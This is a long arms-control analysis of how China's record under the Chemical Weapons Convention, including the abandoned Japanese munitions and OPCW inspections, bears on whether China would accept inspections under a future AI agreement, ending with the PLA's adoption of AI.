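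Japan made at least seven million chemical munitions before 1945, according to Evans, and more than half of them were still unaccounted for in 1997. As defeat approached, Japanese troops buried shells or dumped them in rivers and lakes, and burned their records. Chinese authorities have since found weapons at more than 120 sites. They say the weapons have injured or killed over 2,000 people since the war.

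According to China, the draft treaty texts of 1990 and 1991 already reflected a consensus that the convention should deal with abandoned weapons. In February 1992, during the last year of negotiations, its delegation told the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva forum drafting the convention, that China had found about 2.3 million abandoned munitions. It had destroyed or treated some 300,000, leaving about two million. The delegation admitted that most were still underground and that nobody could confirm the number without digging.

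China's papers that month did not name Japan in their titles or opening claims. China (1992) referred to weapons left by "a foreign state", and two days later, in *Proposals on the Issue of Abandoned Chemical Weapons* (1992), asked for a just solution as an essential part of the convention. In June, ten other countries, including India, Iran, Mexico and Pakistan, joined China in presenting *Working paper on abandoned chemical weapons* (1992), which proposed amendments. Japan wanted to settle its dispute with China directly, outside the Geneva talks.

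Japan's estimates were much lower. In 1996 a Japanese team surveyed Haerbaling, a burial site near Dunhua in Jilin province. It found 450 munitions in a cubic metre of one pit and 465 in a cubic metre of another. It extrapolated from these samples to 700,000 munitions for the whole province, where China had claimed 1.8 million. The Japanese government's *Budget for the Destruction of Abandoned Chemical Weapons in China* (1999) gave 700,000 as the estimate for all of China, based on joint investigations.

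By February 2026, Japan had declared 183,133 items to the OPCW, about a quarter of its own early estimate and less than a tenth of China's estimate of two million. These declarations leave out whatever is still buried, so the true total could be much higher. But China gave no total in its 2023 paper, which suggests that it no longer puts much weight on its estimate.

### What the convention requires of Japan

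The convention defines an abandoned chemical weapon as one that a country left on another's territory after 1 January 1925 without the other's consent. Japan's Cabinet Office, in *Abandoned Chemical Weapons (ACW) projects in China*, quotes the clauses that bind Japan. A member must destroy every chemical weapon it abandoned on another member's territory and provide "all necessary financial, technical, expert, facility as well as other resources". The country where the weapons lie has to provide only "appropriate cooperation".

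The convention requires a member to destroy chemical weapons it left on another member's territory, so Japan would have owed China nothing under it if China had stayed out. Evans notes that a member must itself destroy the weapons on its territory if the country that left them is unknown or outside the treaty. China and Japan were both members from the day the convention took effect, so the duty fell on Japan.

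Both governments had to declare what they knew about the weapons within 30 days. OPCW inspectors then examine the weapons to decide who made them and whether they are still usable. The destruction deadlines for stockpiles, 2007 or at the latest 2012, also apply to these weapons, but the Executive Council can extend them for weapons made between 1925 and 1946 that have decayed too far to use.

Members need not dig up weapons that were buried before 1977 and are still in the ground. But once a shell is dug up, they must declare it within 180 days and destroy it, so every cache that China uncovers adds to Japan's work and costs. The convention was unclear about weapons found after the deadline, though Evans thought that its spirit required Japan to destroy those too. Japan has since accepted this for any weapons that joint investigations confirm.

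### What direct talks had produced

Japan and China had been working on the problem together since 1991, and Evans lists six joint surveys before the convention took effect. In the first, in June 1991, experts identified six of 50 shells at Shijiazhuang, in Hebei province, as Japanese. The second did not begin until February 1995. A team sealed containers of mustard and other agents around Nanjing, and the Japanese side acknowledged that its army had left some chemical weapons behind. Later that year another team identified about 360 munitions from Haerbaling as Japanese.

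By Evans's account, these visits covered a small share of the weapons China had listed in 1992 and produced virtually no new discoveries. They did help Japanese officials prepare a budget and judge where a destruction plant could go. But as of 1997, the two governments had published no plan for destroying the weapons, and only China had destroyed any.

The Japanese government moved faster after April 1997. It set up a council of officials for the problem that August, and in July 1998 its Cabinet Secretariat asked companies to propose destruction methods (*Invitation for Submission of Technology Proposal*, 1998). It opened a dedicated office in April 1999. In Beijing on 30 July 1999, the two governments signed a memorandum based on the convention, according to Japan's notice of the *Signing of the Memorandum of Understanding between Japan and China* (1999). China Daily (2006) reported that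 Japan agreed to supply all the money, equipment and staff and to finish by the end of 2007.

Some of this might have happened without the convention. Japan had admitted some responsibility before the convention bound it, and it had its own reasons to want good relations with Beijing. But the surveys became frequent only after the convention opened for signature in 1993, so even the later direct talks took place when the obligation was already expected. The convention clearly added a duty to pay, a deadline and an outside body to which Japan must report.

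### Four missed deadlines

Japanese teams first excavated weapons in September 2000, at Beian in the north-eastern province of Heilongjiang. They began destroying weapons only in October 2010, with a mobile plant in Nanjing, according to *Development of the ACW projects* by Japan's Cabinet Office. That was almost three years after the original deadline. The Executive Council has had to reset the timetable four times.

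| Executive Council decision | Deadline Japan could not meet | Next main deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July 2006 | 2007 | 2012 |
| 15 February 2012 | 2012 | 2016 |
| 9 March 2017 | 2016 | 2022 |
| 4 October 2022 | 2022 | End of 2027 |

The plan now in force is looser than the date in the last row suggests. In the OPCW's *Destruction Plan Beyond the Year 2022 for the Chemical Weapons* (2022), Japan undertook to clear Haerbaling by the end of 2027, using large new plants, and to destroy by the same date all weapons in Chinese storehouses that it had declared by the end of 2022. Three other burial areas, Jiamusi, Shangzhi and Hunchun, have no completion date. Japan promised only a medium- to long-term plan for them and its "best efforts" to carry it out. At Liaoyuan in Jilin, it was to start destruction in early 2026 and finish "as early as possible".

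Japan also promised its best efforts to finish digging at Mudanjiang by the end of 2025. The work was still incomplete in September 2026, according to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *OPCW’s visit to China offers an objective view*. Such dates slip because the work is extensive and its full scope is uncertain. At Mudanjiang, Chinese and Japanese teams have carried out more than ten investigations and excavations and recovered over 20,000 chemical munitions, and China expects it may find more burial sites in the area, according to Global Times in *Japanese delegation shocked by hazards of chemical weapons left by invading army*.

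Japanese diplomats regularly give the OPCW running totals. Japan (2022) reported having destroyed about 60,000 items. In 2025, Japan gave figures for the end of May and updated them for August, and Nakano (2025) updated them again for October in *Statement*. The newest figures come from Japan's ambassador, Michii (2026), in *Statement*.

| Date | Declared | Destroyed | Still to destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
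| Early 2022 | About 90,000 (collected) | About 60,000 | About 30,000 |
| End of May 2025 | About 153,700 | About 127,000 | About 26,700 |
| End of August 2025 | 163,714 | About 133,659 | About 30,000 |
| End of October 2025 | About 170,000 | Nearly 140,000 | About 30,000 |
| End of February 2026 | 183,133 | 149,378 | 33,755 |

Japan destroyed about 1,800 items a month between early 2022 and May 2025, and about 2,500 a month in the nine months after that. But it declared about 3,300 a month over those nine months, so the backlog grew. At the recent pace, Japan could destroy roughly 55,000 more items by the end of 2027, which would be enough for everything it had declared by February 2026 but not for a large number of new finds.

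Haerbaling is the biggest uncertainty. Around 2010, Japan's Cabinet Office estimated that 300,000 to 400,000 munitions were still buried there and elsewhere in China, in addition to the 47,000 already recovered. If the lower estimate was right, nearly 200,000 would remain, and Japan would need more than six years to destroy them at its recent pace.

The OPCW has apparently not set a new date. In late November 2026 Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) still described the 2022 plan as the latest and reported China's warning that Japan might miss a fifth deadline.

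### How China uses the claim

China raises Japan's abandoned chemical weapons at the OPCW's main meetings and has gained support there. At the annual conference of members in November 2025, its delegate Wang Daxue blamed the delays on too little attention, too little money and Japan's failure to say where the weapons were. Japan had just reported spending 6.8 per cent less on the project than the year before. More than a dozen countries, including Russia, South Africa and Tunisia, backed China, according to Xinhua's *China urges Japan to speed up disposal of abandoned chemical weapons* (2025). The Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, called for stronger OPCW supervision. Fernando Arias, then the OPCW's Director-General, said the world could not finish destroying its chemical weapons until Japan had finished in China.

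China's ambassador to the OPCW went further in March 2026, telling the Executive Council that Japan had repeatedly betrayed the goodwill China showed by letting it destroy the weapons on Chinese soil (*Statement by H.E. Ambassador Shen Bo*, 2026). He also called recent remarks about Taiwan by Japan's prime minister evidence of a drive to remilitarize. The treaty's meetings on chemical weapons thus gave China a regular occasion to accuse Japan of reviving its wartime ambitions.

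In the same speech, Shen asked for more OPCW monitoring and verification of Japan's work and repeated China's objection to the OPCW teams that identify who has used chemical weapons. China wants close supervision when it is the injured party but resists giving the OPCW more power to assign blame in other cases.

China's foreign ministry repeated the demand in April 2026, on the convention's anniversary, and again in July, on the anniversary of the memorandum. At the annual conference in November, China held a separate event on the weapons, and more than 100 representatives from over 40 countries attended. Its delegation said Japan had cut the project's budget by 22 per cent from 2025 while raising defence spending. A day later, a defence ministry spokesperson attacked right-wing Japanese claims that the weapons had become harmless and that Japan's liability had expired, as Xinhua reported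 in *China urges Japan to accelerate disposal of abandoned chemical weapons* (2026).

Countries sometimes support China at these meetings for reasons unrelated to the weapons. A Russian diplomat told the November event that Japan had a legal and moral obligation to remove them, but Russia had its own reasons to welcome criticism of Japan, which has repeatedly pressed Russia over the suspected use of riot control agents in Ukraine.

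Japan's account of the same record is much more favourable. Nakano told members in 2025 that Japan had "consistently dedicated substantial resources" to the work, and other Japanese statements stress the people and money involved. The work is unusually hard because the shells are corroded, some lie under water, and the Japanese army burned its records. German specialists at Munster recovered 10,559 old toxic munitions between 1978 and 1994. Japan destroyed about twice that number in the nine months to February 2026.

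Technical difficulty excuses only part of Japan's delay. Japan took 13 years to destroy its first item, and China says Japan still has not provided full information about burial sites. The budget cuts are also hard to reconcile with a deadline only a year away, although Japan's published totals run only to February 2026, too early to show the effect of the cuts.

### The inspections China accepted in return

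China had to open these sites to the OPCW, and they account for roughly a quarter of the inspections it has received. Evans writes that the convention allows inspectors at a storage site to install monitoring equipment and stay until the last weapon has left. China must also admit Japanese officials and workers. It has helped with excavations several hundred times and provided storehouses for the shells.

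China has gone beyond what it had to accept. Since 2013 it has invited Executive Council delegations to see the work, and during the pandemic it offered virtual visits and remote inspections. The seventh delegation came from 31 August to 5 September 2026. The OPCW's new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, and envoys from 12 countries visited Hunchun, Dunhua and Haerbaling.

This openness exposed few of China's secrets, because the inspectors are checking whether Japan is meeting its obligations. China's willingness to host them is weak evidence of how it would treat inspectors checking its own AI developers, unless an AI agreement also let China check something on the American side.

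### How much the leverage has achieved

China's claim under the treaty has kept Japan working even when relations were bad. Japan continued to declare and destroy weapons while the two governments quarrelled over Taiwan in the winter of 2025–26, destroying more than 9,000 items between the end of October and the end of February. A purely voluntary programme would have been easier to suspend. In 1995, for example, Japan froze grant aid to China over Chinese nuclear tests.

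The claim has been much less effective at making Japan hurry. The convention has no automatic fine for a late member, and the Council has responded to each missed deadline by setting a new one. China joined Japan in writing and submitting the extension plans that the Council adopted in 2017 and 2022, because its alternatives were to accept a Japanese programme without an agreed schedule or to pay for the destruction itself. If Japan misses the 2027 date, China will probably criticize it in The Hague and then negotiate a fifth timetable with it.

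## Do these conditions explain why China joined?

All four conditions made the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) easier for China to accept, but that doesn't prove they explain its decision. China joined only once, so nobody can test whether it would have joined without one of them. Outsiders also know little about how Beijing decided. Gill and Medeiros noted in 2000 that Chinese writing on arms control described policy but gave little insight into how officials made it. Nuclear policy specialist Tong Zhao's 2022 review of mainstream Chinese thinking and practice, *China's Approach to Arms Control Verification*, still drew on publicly available sources. Such sources show what China said and did, but rarely what its officials argued about in private.

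These conditions can still be tested. If another explanation fits the record better, they matter less than they seem to. If they do matter, China's response to agreements that lacked some of them should have been different.

### Concern for its image

China ratified the convention while it was trying to repair its reputation after the Tiananmen crackdown, and staying out would have left it alongside Iraq, Libya and North Korea. A government would have joined whether it wanted to look respectable or simply found the treaty's obligations easy to accept. Only agreements with burdensome obligations can separate the two motives, because a government that cared above all about its image would accept those too if most of the world wanted it to.

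China's decision to sign the nuclear test ban is the best evidence that its image matters to it. According to Gill and Medeiros, who interviewed Chinese officials, the Foreign Ministry argued that China's stature as a responsible great power was at stake, and that signing would help keep the world peaceful enough for China's economy to grow. Much of the military and the weapons laboratories wanted more tests, but the leadership sided with the Foreign Ministry.

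Concern for its image had less influence on China in a smaller matter, the UN Register of Conventional Arms. The Register is a voluntary list meant to build trust between governments, and China reported its arms imports and exports to it every year from 1993. It sent no report in 1998 or 1999, in protest at the United States listing American arms sales to Taiwan. Reporting was a small burden and everyone could see that the reports were missing, but Taiwan mattered more to China. China has since resumed reporting.

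China also tended to reveal little when it became more open out of concern for its image. When its neighbours in a regional security forum pressed for more transparency, China published its first white paper on arms control in November 1995, but most of the information in it was already public.

Concern for its image therefore probably helped persuade China to join the CWC, and might have been enough by itself for a treaty that required China to give up so little. That concern is a weaker guide to what China would do if inspectors wanted to see something its army valued.

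### Learning through experts and institutions

Another possibility is that Chinese diplomats, officers and scientists came to believe, after years of negotiations, that inspections make China safer. In a 1996 article on China's arms control policy, *Learning versus adaptation*, the political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston distinguished learning, which changes what officials believe about security, from adaptation, which changes only their policy in response to new pressures. A new belief about inspections in general could carry over to AI, whereas an adjustment to the pressures around one chemical treaty might not.

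If learning drove the decision, the experts and institutions should have come first, but the Foreign Ministry set up its arms control department in autumn 1997, months after China ratified the CWC. One of the department's four divisions handled chemical and biological matters, including China's compliance with the convention. The department looks more like a result of the treaty than a cause of it.

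China did have some arms control expertise earlier. The commission that oversaw its defence industry had its own arms control division, and Chinese officers took part in the test ban talks in Geneva. One of them, Zou Yunhua, wrote in January 1994 that a test ban was "an inevitable development", though this does not necessarily mean that Zou thought it desirable.

Officials' arguments for the test ban point to adaptation. The Foreign Ministry defended the ban by citing China's reputation, its economic growth and the prospect of American and Russian disarmament. Gill and Medeiros concluded that the leadership justified its decision in terms of national interest and had not adopted a "co-operative security" outlook, in which each side feels safer because the other can see what it is doing. This is indirect evidence about the CWC, because the debate they reconstructed was about nuclear tests.

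Learning may explain more of what China did after 1997. China joined the Zangger Committee, which coordinates nuclear export controls, in 1997 and the larger Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004, according to *China's Non-Proliferation Policy and Measures* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025). The ministry also says that Chinese experts took part in both UN expert groups on verifying nuclear disarmament. China's State Council Information Office advocates a binding addition to the Biological Weapons Convention with "an effective verification mechanism". China would give up little under that proposal if, as it says, it has no biological weapons.

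Officials who have collected chemical declarations for nearly thirty years could probably set up a similar system for data centres faster than officials without that experience. They would also know more than most about negotiating limits on what inspectors may see.

### The vote in Washington

China ratified the CWC in April 1997, the day after the US Senate approved it. If China was waiting for Washington, its decision depended less on the four conditions than on what its main rival did.

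China issued its list of controlled chemicals in 1996, before the Senate voted. Such a list is the basis for deciding which factories must file declarations, so the Senate's vote did not start China's preparations. But a list of chemicals commits a government to very little, so Beijing could still have prepared everything and held back the last step until the vote.

The treaty's timetable explains the date of China's ratification equally well. By ratifying before 29 April, China became an original member, a status that China's State Council Information Office still mentions in its 2025 white paper. A government that wanted this status but preferred to delay as long as possible would have ratified in the same week, whatever the Senate did.

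China's conduct over other agreements is a better test. Neither China nor the United States has ratified the test ban, as Connecticut Public (2026) reported. Russia ratified it and later withdrew, according to Responsible Statecraft, but China didn't follow Russia in ratifying. This fits the idea that China follows Washington's lead. However, in 1998 China signed the Additional Protocol, which gives nuclear inspectors wider access, and by early 2002 it was the first recognized nuclear-weapon state to complete the legal steps to bring the agreement into force. So China doesn't always wait for Washington, at least when an agreement doesn't affect its weapons.

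American membership also strengthened two of the four conditions. It required a much better armed rival to destroy its chemical weapons under inspection, and it extended the trade rules to a far larger share of the world market. If the Senate had rejected the treaty, joining would have required China to admit inspectors to its factories while American factories and depots stayed closed to them. China might still have joined, because the trade ban and the claim against Japan would have remained. But the choice would have been harder, so American participation may be a fifth condition.

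### The search of the *Yinhe*

In the summer of 1993, American intelligence agencies believed that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons from the port of Dalian to Iran. One American diplomat recalled in ADST's *Spy vs Spy* (2018) that US diplomats first raised the matter indirectly, by asking the Chinese Foreign Ministry whether Chinese law forbade selling such a chemical abroad. The ministry replied the next day that selling it to Iran would be illegal. Washington then decided to have its ambassador, Stapleton Roy, tell the ministry about the suspected cargo.

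US Navy ships and aircraft followed the *Yinhe* in the Persian Gulf for nearly a month. President Jiang Zemin told US congressmen that the ship carried no banned ingredients, and China offered to let others check the cargo at Dubai, according to The Independent. Saudi inspectors eventually searched the ship with help from American experts. China's Foreign Ministry announced that they had found neither thiodiglycol, which can be turned into mustard gas, nor thionyl chloride, which is used to make nerve gas. China then demanded a public apology and compensation, and called the United States a "self-styled world cop", according to the Los Angeles Times' *China Asks U.S. Apology, Damages for Search of Ship*.

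There is some doubt about whether the Americans were simply mistaken. When China announced the result, the Los Angeles Times (1993) could not establish whether the inspectors had looked into all 600 containers or only the 24 to 26 thought to be bound for Iran. Hua Di, a researcher who had written about China's arms exporters, later said that the Chinese side had taken the chemicals off the ship and assumed that an American agent would tell Washington. According to the Stanford University News Service, he did not think Beijing had set a trap. If he was right, the American information was out of date rather than invented. But this is one man's account, and a search of the ship could not confirm or refute it.

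The affair cannot explain why China signed the CWC, because China signed in January 1993, some months before it. It could have made China either more or less willing to ratify. China might have come to prefer the CWC's neutral inspectors, and its protection against abusive requests, to a search watched by the US Navy. But it might equally have concluded that any foreign accusation could end in a humiliating search.

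If the *Yinhe* affair had pushed China towards ratifying, its officials would have had good reason to say so, because the story made them look good. Gill and Medeiros discuss American pressure over Chinese arms sales to Iran at length but don't mention the ship. The four years China took to ratify aren't evidence of a grudge either, because the convention itself was slow to collect the ratifications it needed. The affair therefore does little to explain why China joined.

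China did, however, agree to a search that its accuser had demanded, in a foreign port and with the accuser's experts present. This was closer to a challenge inspection than any OPCW inspection of China has been. But China agreed under heavy pressure, and the search was of a merchant ship whose cargo it said was harmless, so it is weak evidence of how China would respond to a similar demand to inspect a military laboratory.

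### Agreements that lacked some of the conditions

None of these explanations replaces the four conditions, though China's concern for its image and American membership in the treaty probably also encouraged it to join. China's nuclear agreements are a different test of the conditions, because nuclear weapons matter to its army in a way that chemical weapons did not.

| Agreement | What China's military would give up | What China would gain | China's position in late 2026 |
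|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Nothing it seems to have still wanted | Protection for its trade and a claim against Japan | Member, with more inspections than any other country |
| Nuclear safeguards | Nothing, since weapons sites stay outside | Good standing in civilian nuclear trade | Admits inspectors to sites it has offered |
| Nuclear test ban | New test explosions | A better image and the return of Japanese aid | Signed but not ratified |
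| Three-way nuclear limits | Part of a growing arsenal and some of its secrecy | Limits on two much larger arsenals | Refuses to negotiate limits but has agreed to talk about risks |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations and laboratories to bombs. These checks, called safeguards, are compulsory for countries that joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. China joined the treaty in 1992 as a recognized nuclear power, so it could have kept inspectors out. It made a real concession by voluntarily placing civilian sites under safeguards.

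China has more control over inspections under IAEA safeguards than under the CWC. The CWC's terms determine which sites are open to inspection, whereas IAEA inspectors in China see only the sites China has offered, which do not include the factories that supply its warheads. This arrangement shows that China can accept foreign inspectors in an advanced industry, provided that it decides which sites count as civilian and which as military.

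The nuclear industry also shows the limits of trade as an incentive. In the 1990s the United States offered to activate a dormant 1985 agreement on nuclear cooperation if China stopped helping Iran's nuclear programme, among other things. China gave written assurances in October 1997. Several Chinese officials later told Gill and Medeiros that the leadership had mainly wanted better relations with Washington. China's nuclear industry did not push hard for the deal, because it could already get reactor technology from Russia, France and Canada. If China had stayed outside the CWC, a Chinese maker of thiodiglycol would have had far fewer alternatives.

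The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty provides for a worldwide network of monitoring stations and for short-notice inspections of places where a country may have set off a nuclear explosion. China slowed the negotiations with its positions on inspection procedures and on an exception for "peaceful" nuclear explosions. Gill and Medeiros think this delay gave its scientists more time. China carried out six tests from June 1994 to July 1996, about twice its average pace. In early June 1996 it announced that it would stop after one more test, and shortly afterwards it dropped its main objections.

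China's weapons scientists had argued that the country was "not technically ready" to stop testing. They feared that the United States could keep its warheads reliable without tests, and might build missile defences that would leave China's smaller force unable to retaliate. But China may have been further ahead than Western analysts thought. In 1999 its government revealed that it had mastered the neutron bomb and the miniaturization of warheads in the 1970s and 1980s. So China probably gave up much less by signing when it did than it would have in 1994. Even so, the government's announcement that testing would end included a long tribute to the scientists and soldiers who had built the bomb, apparently to soothe them.

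The treaty has never come into force, so China's acceptance of these inspections remains on paper. This mattered in early 2026, after American officials accused China of a secret test in June 2020. The treaty organization's sensors had recorded two small seismic events 12 seconds apart, too weak to count as likely nuclear explosions, and it could not determine their cause. NORSAR, an independent Norwegian monitoring institute, could neither confirm nor refute a test. An inspection might have helped settle the matter, but as JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026) explains, nobody can request one until the treaty is in force.

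The United States shares responsibility for this because it hasn't ratified the treaty either. A US government report quoted in The War Zone's *China Secretly Testing Nuclear Weapons And Covering Its Tracks, U.S. Alleges* also accused China of frequently blocking data from monitoring stations on its own territory. If that is true, China has restricted even the checks it accepted voluntarily. The accusation comes from a rival government, so it deserves some caution.

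China has rejected three-way nuclear arms talks with the United States and Russia since 2019. Its foreign ministry called the idea "neither reasonable nor realistic", according to TRT World's *Beijing rejects Trump's call to include China in denuclearisation talks with Russia*. China's main argument is that its arsenal is much smaller. In January 2026 China had about 620 warheads, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates in UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*. But the gap is narrowing, and the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 operational warheads by 2030.

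China held arms control consultations with the United States in 2023, but suspended them in 2024 to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen, the first three-way meeting of their countries' leaders. Xi called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons. Jiang Zemin had used much the same phrase in 1999, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026) notes.

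Trump, Xi and Putin agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. A three-way discussion of this kind is new for China. The declaration contained no timetable, agenda or commitment to negotiate limits, according to an analysis summarized in Lebanon24's *تعهّد نووي يجمع ترامب وشي وبوتين... لكن هل يتحوّل إلى اتفاق؟*. On the flight home, Trump told Reuters that Xi agreed with the concept of limits, but that it was hard for any country to give up half its weapons, according to Cyprus Mail's *Trump dampens hopes of nuclear arms deal with Russia and China* (2026).

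China calls for total abolition but refuses to discuss numbers. This may be partly hypocrisy, but it also fits a long-standing preference for declaring principles. *China on Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Strategic Stability* (2019) contrasts China's reliance on declarations of intent, rules of behaviour and self-restraint with the American emphasis on numerical limits, detailed verification and openness. The Toda Peace Institute's *China's Expanding Arms Control Agenda and East Asian Security* likewise finds that China's principles come without operational detail or commitments on verification.

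This preference has a military reason. A country with a small arsenal may rely on its enemies not knowing exactly what it has or where, a protection that a country with thousands of warheads doesn't need. Gill and Medeiros describe concealment as a traditional part of the Chinese army's idea of deterrence. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control* suggests that giving up secrecy about the arsenal could mean that China was moving away from its defensive nuclear posture. China's refusal to open its nuclear forces therefore suggests that it objects when inspection would expose a weakness, not necessarily to inspection as such.

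China has been more flexible about small voluntary steps. It gave the United States and other countries advance notice of two missile tests in the Pacific, in 2024 and 2026, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. But it has rejected calls for any new agreement that would require it to give such notice.

Across these cases, the military value of what inspectors would see explains China's behaviour better than the other conditions do. Nuclear limits would give China leverage over the world's two largest arsenals, which is worth much more than a claim against Japan, yet it still refuses them. Four agreements are too few to settle the question, particularly since they differ in other ways, such as China's weaker position in nuclear arms. But they make it hard to argue that trade or leverage would have brought China into the CWC if its generals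 had wanted to keep chemical weapons.

### The inspections that China kept accepting

China's conduct since 1997 is the best evidence that it had reasons for membership beyond the light burden involved. It kept admitting inspectors as its chemical industry grew and inspections accumulated, and it reported more than 726 inspections by July 2025. A government that joined only because the burden was light might have begun to obstruct them. In a position paper to the OPCW, China (2023) judged that industry verification had "performed effectively overall".

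A cumulative total can only go up, however. The yearly number of industry inspections has hardly changed, so the burden on Chinese companies has remained light. China's total rose by 80 between April 2023 and the end of 2024, but if its categories stayed the same, 47 of these inspections were outside industry and mostly concerned the weapons Japan had left behind.

The continuity is still impressive, because China curtailed other forms of openness during political disputes. It cut back exchanges with the American military after the United States bombed its embassy in Belgrade in May 1999. Disputes over Taiwan led it to stop reporting to the arms register and to suspend the nuclear consultations. OPCW inspections continued through 2024, the year of that suspension. China could drop the consultations without breaking any promise, whereas turning away chemical inspectors would have violated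 a treaty and given Japan an excuse to stop paying.

China's record on chemical inspections is better evidence that it would comply with an AI agreement than that it would join one. If China ever ratified a treaty with routine AI inspections, that record would be a good reason to expect it to admit the inspectors, at least to the sites it had declared.

### How much should joining change anyone's mind?

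A simple calculation shows why the burden of joining matters so much. Nobody has measured the numbers, so the ones used here are illustrative, and readers can replace them with their own.

Suppose that before learning anything about the CWC, someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that China is "willing", meaning that it would accept foreign inspection in areas it values. Imagine 1,000 possible versions of China, 200 willing and 800 unwilling. If the treaty requires China to give up little that it values, 95 per cent of the willing versions and 90 per cent of the unwilling ones might join, which makes 190 willing members and 720 unwilling ones. Learning that China joined then raises the chance that it is willing to 190 out of 910, or about 21 per cent.

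Now suppose the treaty is demanding, so that 60 per cent of the willing versions join but only 10 per cent of the unwilling ones. There would be 120 willing members and 80 unwilling ones, and the chance that a member is willing rises to 60 per cent.

| Kind of treaty | Willing versions that join | Unwilling versions that join | Chance that a member is willing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 190 of 200 | 720 of 800 | About 21% |
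| Costly | 120 of 200 | 80 of 800 | 60% |

The four conditions are why the CWC is in the first row. A country with no stockpile, no strong military interest in gas, exports to protect and a claim to press would probably have joined whether or not it liked inspections. The cases of Russia and Iran also suggest that a country can join without welcoming inspections. Both belong to the convention, and the United States has formally certified that both are violating it.

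Someone who takes the chemical record as a good sign could object that fewer than 90 per cent of the unwilling versions would have joined. The CWC also obliges members to admit challenge inspectors, and a government strongly opposed to foreign inspectors might have refused to accept that. If only 70 per cent of the unwilling versions had joined, the estimate would rise to about 25 per cent. For the estimate to reach 50 per cent, that share would have to fall to about 24 per cent, assuming 95 per cent of the willing versions still joined.

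## How much do China's army and economy depend on AI?

China gave up little by joining the CWC because its army seems to have had no further use for gas and its chemical companies could keep producing under inspection. An AI agreement would affect a technology that Xi Jinping has told the armed forces to adopt and that his government has put at the centre of its economic plans. Neither the army nor the economy depends heavily on AI yet, so China's stake is mostly in what it expects AI to do over the next ten years.

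### What intelligentized warfare means

The Chinese military uses the term "intelligentized warfare" for war in which command, sensing and weapons all rely on AI. The Japanese business magazine article *中国軍が猛進する｢智能化戦争｣と新たに掲げる第3の作戦｢控制戦｣の実態* (Toyo Keizai) traces the term's first official use to China's 2019 defence white paper, which described this kind of war as beginning to appear. The government has never published a definition. In a leading definition, Li Minghai, a senior colonel who teaches at China's National Defence University, describes a single integrated war fought on land, at sea, in the air, in space, on computer networks and in people's minds, using intelligent weapons and matching tactics, and supported by a network of connected devices.

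Since 2020 the Communist Party has told the PLA to modernize its equipment, link it through networks, and adopt AI at the same time. The PLA is therefore adding AI while it is still replacing old hardware.

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explain in *China's Military AI Wish List* why AI appeals to Chinese planners. They describe a doctrine in which the PLA wins by paralysing enemy forces, striking the communications, sensors and headquarters that coordinate them. To hit an American aircraft carrier, for example, the PLA would have to match partial and sometimes conflicting traces from satellites, radar and underwater sensors, identify the carrier, choose a weapon and pass on the position before the ship moved. Staff officers can do this, but slowly. The PLA hopes AI will speed up the work and make up for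 weaknesses it sees in its officer corps.

These ideas have reached the highest level of policy. In its plan for 2026–2030, translated in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the government promises to speed up development of "unmanned, intelligent combat forces" and build an "intelligent military system". On 30 July 2026, Xi repeated the second goal to the Politburo, the party's senior leadership, but said the army should get there "gradually", according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026).

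Some officers also see AI as a chance to overtake the United States. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, called it a "rare opportunity" to pass competitors "on the curve", according to CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*. The Pentagon told Congress in 2025 that China regards intelligentized warfare as "the next revolution in military affairs", according to California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*. Chinese generals do not seem to have described nerve gas this way in the 1990s.

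### What the army is buying and testing

Military doctrine can describe far more than an army actually does, so purchases are better evidence. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, and read a large subset closely. The PLA wanted software to forecast political unrest from news and social media, to find American ships and submarines, to recognize people by their gait, and to make and detect deepfakes. It also requested a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

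Most of these projects were small, with deadlines of three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. Probasco and colleagues take this as a sign of experimentation and rapid prototyping. Their sample leaves out classified projects, which the PLA doesn't advertise, and the most important projects are probably classified. The public requests therefore show that the army's interest in AI is broad, but not how much it relies on the results.

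An earlier CSET study found 343 AI contracts in a sample of more than 66,000 purchasing records from 2020, or about one in 200. The two studies don't reliably show a huge increase, because the later one counted requests, not signed contracts, and included goods such as virtual reality headsets and data systems.

Recent exercises show AI in training more clearly than in combat units. *用好AI为战斗力赋能，“虚拟战场”越来越接近实战* (张, 李 and 毛, 2026), a report for the army's newspaper, describes a Rocket Force brigade that had used AI to upgrade its simulator. Soldiers had complained that the older version felt like a video game. The new system copies the positions of real troops into a virtual battlefield, adds a computer-run opponent, and scores each crew on its reaction time. In the exercise the reporters watched, an unidentified aircraft flew towards the brigade's position and resisted jamming, so the crew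 had to aim a weapon at it. In a commentary published with the report, Zhang Kejin, one of the reporters, told Chinese soldiers that they must master AI as a new tool.

Pilots at an air force brigade in southern China are practising with simulated drone escorts, according to UA.News' *China adds drone simulations to fighter pilot training*. Chinese television has shown the GJ-11, a stealth drone, operating alongside crewed J-16 and J-20 fighters, and a US Air Force institute reports that Chinese units have helped test such tactics since at least 2024. Army footage in China Military Online's *Unmanned Equipment Deployed in Combat Training* (2026) shows troops training with robot dogs and small drones. Such footage is weak evidence of AI, since a soldier can steer a robot dog by remote control.

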